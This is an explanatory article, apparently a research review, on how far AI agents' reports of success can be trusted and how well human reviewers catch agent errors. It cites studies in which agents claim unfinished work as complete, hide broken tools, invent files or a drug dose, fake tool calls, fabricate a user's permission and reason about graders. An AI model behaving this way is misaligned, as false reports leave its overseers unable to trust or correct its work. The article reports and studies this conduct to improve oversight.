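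| Type of statement | Reported accuracy | Implied count | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 | 74% to 92% |
| Literature review | 82.1% | 23 of 28 | 64% to 92% |
| Synthesis or interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 | 36% to 77% |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 | 71% to 86% |

The counts follow from the percentages and the total of 102, and the intervals come from the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions. With only 19 synthesis statements, their true accuracy could be anywhere from slightly over one in three to over three in four. There is stronger evidence of a gap between analysis and synthesis, because a gap at least this large would arise by chance only about one time in fifty if both kinds of statement were equally accurate. That calculation treats the statements as independent, but they came from only three reports, so the real uncertainty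 is greater.

In one rejected interpretation, Kosmos drew a weak conclusion from a correct measurement. It had compared brain fats in cooled mice with those in mice kept warm. A group of unsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one class of fats in the cooled mice and 30.0% in the warm ones. Kosmos called this shift "modest yet coherent" and took it as evidence of a mechanism that adapts cell membranes to cold. The evaluator pointed out that the untreated control mice fell between the two groups, at 30.6%, and that nothing showed the change was large enough to preserve the membranes' function. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

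The 57.9% figure probably overstates how often a synthesis in a Kosmos report is sound from beginning to end, because the scientists were told to assume that the underlying findings were correct. In one refuted analysis, for example, Kosmos had apparently mixed up values for some of the mice and reported a very strong correlation where the evaluator found a weak and insignificant one. If a synthesis rests on one data analysis and the two kinds of error are independent, the analysis and the synthesis are both right about half the time (0.855 × 0.579 ≈ 0.49). Kosmos dates from November 2025, and newer systems may do better, but a supervisor still has reason to check a combined conclusion separately, even after confirming every number in it.

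### Why errors do not simply multiply

Multiplying accuracies in this way is the usual explanation for why long tasks fail. If a task has n steps, each step is right with probability q, and the steps are independent, then the probability that all of them are right is

P(all n steps right) = qⁿ

With q at 0.95, this falls below one half after 14 steps, since 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.49. With q at 0.99, it takes 69 steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) conclude from the same arithmetic that a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes.

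The formula counts a run as lost after its first error, but agents often recover. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect of recovery with a model in which agents can correct errors. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of failing for good. If the agent never corrects an error, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of correcting an error at each step, about 60% survive. The rates are invented, but the model illustrates how better correction can help more long runs survive even if the agent makes new errors just as often.

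An agent is more likely to make an error right after another error. In the software runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Suppose that runs of 28 steps, the average length in the software sample, follow the software rates exactly. About 4.8% of all steps would then be wrong, and 42% of runs would contain no error, compared with 25% if errors occurred independently at the same overall rate. The runs with errors would average 2.3 each instead of 1.8. A supervisor who confirms one error therefore has good reason to examine the steps just after it.

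Errors may cluster partly because difficult tasks produce more errors throughout. Sinha and colleagues tested whether earlier errors also directly cause later ones. They gave models the plan and knowledge they needed and, as Wang and colleagues describe it, inserted wrong outputs into the history. The models then made more mistakes. Larger models were no less prone to this, but letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect.

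How much performance drops on longer tasks also depends on the type of task. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, scored ten open models on the share of each task they completed. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 0.44 on tasks of two hours or more. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Adding a memory of earlier steps helped none of the ten models on long tasks. This may be because the memory preserved errors along with useful facts, but the result does not establish the cause.

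Recovery also depends on whether the agent uses the evidence it receives. In the coding study, visible error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones, so the failed runs did not simply lack warnings. Before lock-in, agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones. Part of this gap arises because an agent that locks in early has few steps in which to respond. A supervisor can improve the odds by pointing the agent to a contradiction already in the trace. In the accuracy example, the supervisor only needed to ask, before the agent restored the folder, why Thursday's script had scored 5,200 messages when Monday's had scored 4,000.

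## What an agent's own verdict on its work is worth

An agent usually ends a run by stating that its work is done, correct or verified. This statement is the easiest evidence for a supervisor to get, and when several agents finish at once it may be the only evidence anyone reads. The more often the agent would have made the same statement after failing, the weaker that evidence is.

### Honest errors, overclaims and concealment

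The agent in the accuracy example made an honest error. Its report matches the record of the run, but the agent misunderstood what the record meant.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines an overclaim as a final response that claims some action or degree of completion that the agent's own context contradicts. An agent that lists a file as reviewed without opening it has overclaimed, even if the file contained nothing of interest. To identify an overclaim, a checker needs to know what the agent did but not what it intended.

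Deliberate concealment is harder to prove, because it requires signs that the agent had access to the truth and acted to hide it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes a case that comes close. An agent needed the user's explicit approval for a deletion, so it quoted the user giving permission in words the user had never written. Anthropic's automated monitoring found agents getting around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions and found no long-running strategic deception. A more serious case is the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident, in which agents hacked a platform for sharing AI models while trying to game a test. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from the incident contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

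A supervisor can catch an agent overstating its results by comparing its report with the trace, the record of its work. That comparison won't reveal an honest error, so someone has to test the conclusion itself. If the agent is hiding something, the supervisor can rely only on the parts of the trace that the agent could not tamper with.

### Why agents check their own work badly

When an agent's work is based on a misreading, its tests tend to be based on the same misreading. The accuracy agent checked its repair against the old test file, which it had restored along with the data, so the check was bound to pass. Similarly, an agent that misunderstands a specification may write code that does the wrong thing and then a test that expects it.

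In one developer's tests of browser agents, an agent built on Llama-3.3-70B had to log in to a website. After submitting the password, it saw a "Logout" link and correctly took this as a sign that it was logged in. It then clicked the link, which logged it out, and reported, "Login link is present, indicating a successful login." The agent had looked at the final page, but it took the login link as confirmation of its earlier conclusion.

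Agents also stop looking too soon. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes a session in which Claude monitored a software release. Claude searched for one type of error, found none and reported that the release looked healthy, while 77,000 errors accumulated under other names. Once the problem was known, Claude investigated but undercounted the errors by a factor of 20, because it measured an error it had found without checking what else its search would miss.

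There is weaker evidence that models favour their own output. The generous self-ratings that Anthropic's engineers noticed could also arise because an agent reviewing its own work shares the assumptions behind it. A cleaner test keeps the work the same and changes only who the grader is told wrote it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. It was the first Claude model since Opus 4.7 to do so, which suggests a small bias that varies between models. The bigger problem is probably that an agent repeats its own misreadings when it reviews its work.

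Training may also encourage models to hide gaps in their work. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at many tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader cannot tell whether the work was done, a model may score lower for reporting a gap than for hiding it. Smyth and colleagues suggest another possibility, that training tasks were easy enough for models to do all the work they reported. Training would then never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference would appear only on longer or more tedious tasks.

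The best support for the first explanation comes from OpenAI, which attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation on the models they studied. Anthropic did find that Mythos 5.1 reasoned about graders. In the long coding tasks at the start of its reinforcement learning, most attempts mentioned a grader even though the prompt had not mentioned one, but Anthropic does not think most of this reasoning led to gaming the grader.

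### How much a report of success should change a supervisor's mind

The value of a report can be written as a form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

odds of success after the report = prior odds × P(reports success | succeeded) / P(reports success | failed)

The prior odds are the odds of success a supervisor would give before reading the report, based on similar tasks. A 60% chance of success is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. P(reports success | succeeded) is the share of successful runs that the agent reports as successful, and P(reports success | failed) is the share of failed runs that it reports as successful. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. When this ratio equals 1, the report doesn't change the supervisor's odds.

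Suppose, using invented rates, that an agent succeeds at 60 tasks in 100 and reports success after 98% of its successes and 70% of its failures. The supervisor then receives about 59 true reports of success and 28 false ones. A report of success is 1.4 times as likely after a success as after a failure (the likelihood ratio), so it raises the odds of success from 1.5 to 2.1. The probability that the agent succeeded rises from 60% to about 68%.

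| Evidence (all rates illustrative) | Rate if the work is right | Rate if the work is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Chance of success, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reports success | 98% | 70% | 1.4 | 68% |
| Independent test passes | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 93% |
| Agent's own test passes, sharing its misreading | 95% | 70% | 1.36 | 67% |
| Agent reports failure | 2% | 30% | 0.07 | 9% |

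The independent test is much better evidence than the agent's report because wrong work rarely passes it, although right work passes slightly less often than the agent reports it as a success. A test based on the same misreading as the agent's work loses this advantage, and a pass then adds about as little evidence as the agent's report.

A supervisor can't multiply the likelihood ratios for an agent's report and a test unless the two are independent. If the agent reports success because its own test passed, the report adds little evidence beyond the test result.

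### When agents cannot do the task

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents disclose problems that prevent them from doing what the user asked. They built 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics, then broke a tool, removed a file or supplied a file that did not contain the answer. The prompts did not explicitly pressure the agents to lie. GPT-5, one of the eleven models tested, judged whether each final response disclosed the problem. An agent that guessed or simulated an answer counted as honest if it said so.

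| Obstacle | What counted against the agent | Average over 11 models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-reading tool broken | Did not report the failure | 62.5% | 27.5% to 97.5% |
| File lacks the needed information | Did not report the gap | 76.4% | 55% to 90% |
| File unreadable, similar file nearby | Answered from the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5% to 90% |
| No tool for downloading the file | Did not report the failed download | 72.0% | 30% to 97.5% |
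| Requested file does not exist online | Did not report that it was missing | 60.7% | 0% to 82.5% |

In the last two kinds of task, some agents invented a document, saved it under the requested name and analysed it as if they had downloaded it. On average, they presented such a file as real in 22% of the runs with no download tool and 45% of the runs where the requested file did not exist.

The paper calls this behaviour "upward deception", after employees who hide bad news from their superiors. Its formal definition requires only that the final report makes the task look more successful than the record of the run does, so the rates do not measure intent. But some of the logs rule out honest error. One agent's search for a drug dose returned "Dose found: None", and the agent then gave a specific dose. Inventing a file is closer to concealment, but an agent could also do this because it has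 learned to complete the next step no matter what.

These figures estimate P(reports success | failed) only for failures in which the agent meets an obstacle it cannot remove. They don't measure how often real tasks run into such obstacles. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

The developer of the browser tests measured ordinary failures in a smaller experiment. Two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, attempted each of four simple tasks 20 times, for 160 runs in total. When an agent stopped, a program checked the page against a success condition that the developer had set in advance and never shown to the agent. No agent reported that it had failed. The agents succeeded in 64 runs, falsely reported success in 91, and reached their step limit without giving a verdict in the other five.

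Agents reported success in all 155 runs with a verdict, but only 41% of those runs succeeded. The likelihood ratio was therefore exactly 1, meaning that agents were as likely to report success after failing as after succeeding. The failures were concentrated in certain tasks. Both models logged in correctly every time, but 38 of 40 runs of a counting task ended in false reports. On a deletion task, Mistral Small made 12 false reports and gpt-oss-120b made two.

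In a separate condition, the developer ended the login session halfway through the task, so the login page came back. Mistral Small then reported the problem honestly in 18 of 20 runs. The developer's explanation, that agents report failures that visibly interrupt them and miss subtle ones, is plausible but incomplete, because many of the agents that Guo and colleagues tested left plain error messages out of their reports. One person ran the browser experiment on a few easy tasks with fairly small models, and nobody else has repeated it.

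### When agents could have done the task

Agents also overstate how much work they did when nothing stopped them from doing all of it. Smyth and colleagues gave 12 recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, five file-review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a set of mathematical proofs. The files fitted within every model's context window, and the prompts asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. The researchers counted a file as touched if even one line unique to it reached the agent, then compared the touched files with the agent's report.

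Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). In 53% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything. In 27%, it did not mention the gap, and in 20%, it admitted that the review was partial. The share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, one of the three GPT-5.6 models tested.

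The counts also limit how far a supervisor could trust a claim of full coverage. The agent made 409 false claims, and 366 runs touched every file. Even if the agent claimed full coverage in all 366 of those runs, fewer than half of such claims would have been true.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that touched every file. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the job to subagents made coverage more complete, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading, depending on the model. Some false claims made after delegation may be closer to honest error, since Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without checking them.

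Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may bias the results against Anthropic's models. The rates therefore don't generalise to all agent work, but they show that current models can report a long, tedious review very inaccurately even when their tools work and the request is possible.

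Two other studies come closer to routine work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that false success made up 75.8% of failures on AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps, among agents that explicitly state when they have finished. Rates for individual models ranged from 13% to 89% across the study's two benchmarks. Rates were higher on easier tasks because agents claimed completion after very little exploration. The confident closing language also misled models acting as judges. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) reports a check of ten code fixes that agents in a working system had recorded as made, of which four failed. With so few claims, the true failure rate for that system could be between about 17% and 69%.

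### What developers measure in their own models

Developers report much lower rates. Anthropic searched reinforcement-learning episodes for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. On training tasks shared by all the models, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. In simulated scenarios, Mythos 5.1 also made fewer false claims of completion than earlier models.

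Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of Mythos 5 by its own staff. The model stated an unverified guess as fact in 41 of them, reported work as done or verified when it was not in 16, and invented details it had never observed in three. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 also lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic, according to Smyth and colleagues.

The 0.18% and 53% figures differ partly because they have different denominators. The 53% covers only incomplete reviews, while Anthropic's percentages cover all episodes, including those where the model did the work. Explicit overclaims occurred in 36% of all runs in the file-review study, which is still about 200 times Anthropic's figure. Anthropic built its classifier to flag only clear-cut contradictions, and its training tasks were not selected to encourage a model to skip files. A supervisor can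 take the falling rates as evidence that newer Claude models are more honest than older ones on the same tasks, but should not treat 0.18% as the chance that a particular report is false.

### Getting agents to report more honestly

The most direct remedy is to change what training rewards. OpenAI did this by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. Results since then have been uneven. Guo and colleagues note that GPT-5, which had been trained against deception, always disclosed that a requested file did not exist, but failed to report the problem in 72.5% of runs when the file existed and the agent had no tool to download it.

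The newer GPT-5.6 models, which were trained to admit when a task is impossible, explicitly claimed full coverage in 48% of their incomplete file reviews and gave misleading reports in 94%. Measuring how much the training helped would require a version of the same model without it. But the results show that this training does not reliably teach a model to admit when it has skipped part of a possible task.

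Supervisors can change their instructions more easily than a developer can retrain a model. When Guo and colleagues told three of the worst-performing models not to guess and to report anything unusual, the rate of undisclosed failures on file-reading tasks fell from 64–83% to 25–50%. In the illustration above, cutting the rate of false reports from 70% to 35% would raise the chance that a reported success is real from 68% to 81%.

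The rate of undisclosed failures also depended on the required answer format. Many of the reading tasks required the agent to choose from a list or answer in a fixed data structure, and removing that requirement reduced undisclosed failures by 23 to 40 percentage points. A supervisor who needs a fixed format could include a "could not complete" option, though the study did not test this.

The wording of a prompt can also make an agent's account of its work less complete. Anthropic gave Claude models problems whose answers were exposed in files they were not supposed to use. When the prompt called using these answers "cheating", the models became less likely to mention in their final explanations that they had used them. Even when the prompt explicitly asked Mythos 5 to report leaked information, it did not report it in around 25% of the runs in which it had seen some.

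Supervisors can also ask the agent how confident it is. The same formula applies, because "90% sure" is useful only if the agent says it more often after succeeding than after failing. An agent that misreads a result may be as confident as one that reads it correctly. Anthropic's tests of overconfidence offer indirect evidence. Mythos 5 always admitted that it did not know when asked for the exact command for an unfamiliar program, with no way to look it up. But when a user supplied a subtly wrong command from a teammate, it was more likely than Opus 4.8 to run the command without checking the documentation first. Recognising missing knowledge is evidently easier than doubting a plausible answer already in the context.

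Asking an agent again whether it really checked works better than these results might suggest. In the tests with exposed answers, when a follow-up message specifically asked Claude models whether they had seen the answers, they admitted it in the vast majority of cases. Anthropic also describes a case in which Claude reported that a product could confuse two customers' login credentials. When the user asked whether there was proof, Claude looked at the session it had created for the test, found no events in it, and acknowledged that it had never run the test.

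In both cases, the person asked about something specific. A general "are you sure?" gives the agent no new evidence and may prompt it to repeat its conclusion. Asking which command tested the claim and what it printed sends the agent back to the record and gives the supervisor something to check. This can expose an overclaim, but it is less likely to expose an honest error. The accuracy agent, for example, could easily have named its command and its 91% score.

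### When the agent admits a problem

An admission of failure is usually much better evidence than a claim of success. In the illustration, an admission lowers the chance of success from 60% to 9%, because agents rarely report failure after succeeding. In the file-review study, agents that disclosed an incomplete review missed 77% of the planted defects, more than any other group, so their warnings were well founded. Their reports were also more useful than false claims of completeness, because a supervisor knew that files remained to be read.

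If an agent doesn't admit to a problem, that is weak evidence by comparison that its work is sound, and an agent can mention a problem without making its importance clear. Anthropic gave Claude models a script that treated missing ages as zero. Opus 4.8 corrected the calculation and explained the change. Mythos 5 noticed that two of the 42 records had no age, but kept the zeros and called this a "convention" of the existing script. It also said that the zeros lowered the average and offered to remove them, but a supervisor who skimmed past that note would have accepted an average that was too low.

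## What human reviewers catch and miss

Supervisors who skim past an agent's warning are behaving as people usually do with machines that mostly work. Ten years after Bainbridge warned about operators losing practice, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues linked reliable automation to complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely because it rarely goes wrong. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues later studied automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of seeking other evidence or trusting one's own correct judgement. If the same holds for agents, people will check them less as they succeed more often, and will accept errors that nothing flags.

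### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with a coding agent. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Several said they had stopped evaluating the output and noticed this only when something went visibly wrong, such as a citation to a nonexistent article. The main experiment therefore varied whether the agent's errors were visible.

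Each of 36 participants completed six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. The agent wrote its code directly into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent, but the code had to pass automatic checks before they could submit it. The instructions warned them that these checks covered only basic functions. In each round, the agent delivered one correct solution, one with a silent defect that passed the checks, and one that visibly failed them and included a comment exposing the problem.

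Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%), but the rate varied widely by defect. Nine of 12 people fixed a billing program that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. A different set of defects could have produced a very different overall rate.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether the code worked. After 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 after a catch and 4.12 after a miss.

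Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on the reading and testing that led them to the defect. But repairing a defect also takes time, so the difference doesn't show that reviewers would catch more defects by working longer.

### Where the reviews broke off

Dissanayake and colleagues used messages, test runs and edits to work out how far each review got.

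| Where the review ended | Silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|
| Participant ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Participant made further checks, but only general ones | 23 |
| Participant tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Participant produced evidence of the defect and fixed it | 26 |
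| Participant fixed the defect without a targeted test | 2 |

Participants did more checking than the experiment required in 65 of the 71 tasks, but many of the extra checks could not have exposed the defect. A participant might rerun the supplied example or ask the agent to "check" its code. In the billing task, even a sensible test of cancelled charges would have passed, because the program handled cancellations correctly. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the balance should then be zero.

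Diagnostic evidence is evidence that would look different if the work were wrong. Participants produced such evidence in 35 tasks and fixed the defect in 26 of them (74%). They fixed it in two of the other 36 tasks. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because it is hard to fix a defect without first seeing a sign of it. Still, in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect went unfixed, the participant never produced anything that could have revealed it.

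In the accuracy example, rerunning the agent's final evaluation would give 91% again whether or not the duplicates had caused the drop, so the rerun's likelihood ratio is close to 1. Scoring the repaired model on Thursday's test file of 5,200 messages would give about 84% and disprove the agent's explanation.

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They made extra checks about as often in both rounds, in 92% and then 91% of tasks, but the share of tasks in which they recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. Between the rounds, they saw the results of their first three solutions and learned that they had handed over faulty code. This may have taught them what to look for, though practice could also explain some of the gain. Their average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

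### Feeling thorough

Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work. These ratings distinguished catches from misses better than confidence did, averaging 4.14 after catches and 3.49 after misses. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher on the task where they caught the defect. However, participants gave these ratings afterwards, and finding a defect may itself have made them feel thorough.

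The ratings of thoroughness worked only for comparing one person's reviews with each other. People who generally rated themselves as thorough did not reliably spend longer or run more tests than people who gave lower ratings. A reviewer who feels less careful than usual therefore has reason to look again, but a colleague learns little from "I checked it thoroughly" without a description of the checks. Eye tracking and measurements of heart rate and breathing were not dependable substitutes.

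People can also be confident and wrong when they review a test instead of the code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions written by language models. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's output and raises an error if it isn't. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as chance. Their average confidence was around 4 out of 5 for both kinds.

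One function returned the elements that two lists had in common. When programmers judged two assertions about it, 92% recognized that the correct one was correct, but only 10% recognized that the other was incorrect. The incorrect assertion looked plausible but failed when the first list contained a duplicate. A supervisor who asks an agent to write tests for its own code can face the same difficulty, because someone still has to judge whether the tests are right.

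Written explanations did not help the programmers overall. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, the programmers were more confident than when they had no explanation (4.25 against 3.99) and less accurate than when the explanation was complete. Kaufman and Murali also asked ten other programmers to think aloud. In 18 of the 29 cases where these programmers judged an assertion to be wrong, they worked through an example that would make it fail. They usually did this to confirm a suspicion they already had, so a reviewer who suspects nothing may never construct one.

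### After a visible failure

In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that a failure briefly restores scrutiny and that a single success can wear it away, which would fit the older research on complacency.

The comparison is too small to establish this. The 11 tasks came from six people, and one more catch would have doubled the 9%. The 95% Wilson intervals for the two rates are 31% to 69% and 2% to 38%, and they would be wider if they accounted for each person contributing more than one task. In a test that does account for this, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in 20 if there were no real difference (p = 0.046). The researchers call the result suggestive.

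Participants caught 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If scrutiny simply faded after a failure, detection should have fallen back to about that level. The drop to 9% suggests that chance or differences between the groups contributed, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of each task. Across all orders, participants caught 40% of the silent defects that came after a visible failure, almost the same as before one, so a team can't count on one obvious failure to keep its reviewers alert.

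### What a list of steps hides

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies at Microsoft Research of how well people find errors by reading an agent's trace, the record of what it did. Each involved 12 employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both of the first two. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser for its user. Its interface shows the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

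In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent could not find the children's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer. In another task, the agent's log listed three items in a shopping cart that held two, and the participant believed the log. Participants found the trace wordy, repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else.

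In the second study, the researchers replaced the long trace with three shorter displays, each made by hand from a finished run. Participants could still open the full trace while deciding whether the agent's answer was correct.

| Display | What it emphasises | Wrong answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, in order | 9 of 23 (39%) | 427 seconds |
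| Text with citations | The reasons for the answer, linked to screenshots | 12 of 23 (52%) | 294 seconds |
| Specification | What the answer must satisfy, and what the agent assumed | 15 of 23 (65%) | 542 seconds |

Six of the 12 participants defended a wrong answer by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A flowchart encourages this because it shows the agent's plan, but the error may be in how the agent carried out a step. For example, an agent can sensibly plan to look up a price, compare two options and do the arithmetic, but take the price from the wrong page. The wrong report in the accuracy example would also make a tidy flowchart: find the cause, restore the data, confirm the score.

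The specification did better partly because it showed what the agent had assumed or failed to find. In the aquarium task, for example, the family's state of residence affected the price, and most participants in the first study never noticed that the agent had assumed one. People opened the full trace eight times with the specification, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the cited text. Some complained that the specification was cut off from the agent's process, which may be why they went back to the original evidence. But each display came with different tasks, which could account for some of the difference in detection.

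The third study tested an improved specification on 12 new participants. The specification marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the relevant passages and screenshots. Each participant judged eight answers, four with this specification and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | Requirements and assumptions |
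|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when participants recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new display appeared to help people find errors faster, but it made no meaningful difference to accuracy and left them more confident when they were wrong. The study had 12 participants, so all these estimates are rough. The interval for the effect on time includes the possibility of no difference, and the interval for confidence only just excludes it.

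The published percentages and confidence averages also imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so listing requirements and assumptions did not help this group catch more errors. Accuracy rose only because participants rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new display.

The ticks may explain some of the misplaced confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick beside it. Such a checklist repeats the agent's self-assessment but looks like a separate check. Participants also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere.

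### When an AI helps the reviewer

A reviewer could also ask another model for help. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* with 416 paid online raters, who made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions. For some questions, raters judged whether an AI's message was deceptive, and for others, whether a household robot should refuse an unsafe task. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the group's.

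Some raters worked alone. Others saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in random order, each with a short reason. A third group worked through smaller questions that Gemini 3 Flash had prepared, with the answers it was confident about already filled in.

| | People alone | People with the model's help |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's possible answers: accuracy on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
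| Accuracy on questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini's smaller questions: accuracy on all questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy on questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed because people gained on the questions the model got right and lost on the ones it got wrong. Sonnet alone answered 65.3% of the questions correctly. With its help, groups scored 7.3 percentage points higher on those questions and 16.1 points lower on the remaining 34.7%. The overall change was therefore

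0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 ≈ 4.8 − 5.6 = −0.8 points

This nearly balances out for someone who only wants more correct answers, but it is bad for a supervisor, whose main job is to catch the model's wrong answers. On detailed plans that a robot should have refused as unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with Sonnet and 84.9% with Gemini.

One question described a trading agent that bought shares after several insider tips and mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. According to the answer key, the report was not deceptive. Three people working alone agreed with the key, but all three who saw Sonnet's suggestions called the report deceptive. The second group was less confident than the first. They followed the suggestion despite their doubts, which is an example of automation bias.

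Offering raters alternative answers did not solve the problem. On one set of questions about deception, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. They could not see which answer Sonnet preferred, so its written reasons may have persuaded them. Gemini's smaller questions were supposed to focus people on the points where the model was unsure. But on a set of questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already answered 96% of the smaller questions, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

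The figures do not prove that the assistance caused the fall. Shi and colleagues collected the three sets of judgements in separate studies and have no record of randomly assigning people to them. They also identified the models' errors from separate test runs, whose answers may differ from the advice each rater saw. But detection fell with both models and both kinds of help, and seeing a wrong answer plausibly makes people more likely to repeat it. A monitor that selects evidence for a supervisor could have the same effect if it also gives a verdict.

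The people and the models made different mistakes. On 12.7% of questions, groups working alone were right and Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%, far above either alone. The researchers tried many automatic ways of choosing between them, mostly based on how confident each side was. On average, these did no better than the more accurate side alone.

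### Approval by a single click

A literature review's synthesis is harder to check than a short answer because the reviewer may need to read many papers to know whether it is sound. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) studied trust in such output in *Usable Is Not Enough*. They built CoSLR, which drafts research questions, searches for papers, analyses the ones a researcher selects and writes a review. The researcher must approve the search, the selection of papers and the final report before the system continues.

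Sixty-three people, mostly researchers and students, tried CoSLR for about 15 minutes. They rated their trust in its summaries and reports "without additional human checking" at an average of 3.02 out of 5, and 22 of them (35%) answered 4 or 5. People who expected the system to save more time tended to trust it more, though the rank correlation was a modest 0.30.

These answers describe attitudes after a short trial. Islam and colleagues did not observe whether anyone skipped a check or measure the quality of the reports, so the study can't show whether the trust was misplaced. Some participants may also have taken "additional" to mean checking beyond the required approvals. The design of those approvals is a clearer problem, because each one needs only a single confirmation and the record looks the same whether the researcher has read the cited papers or only clicked the button. About 70%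 of participants said they wanted more opportunities to intervene by hand.

### What raises detection and what raises only confidence

The best-supported way to catch more errors is to test a specific requirement with an input that would expose a failure. To do this, a reviewer has to notice what the existing checks miss. One participant in the coding study saw that the supplied example "did not test case-insensitive behavior", tried mixed uppercase and lowercase letters, and found the defect. The second round of that study suggests that feedback on earlier work may help people choose such tests.

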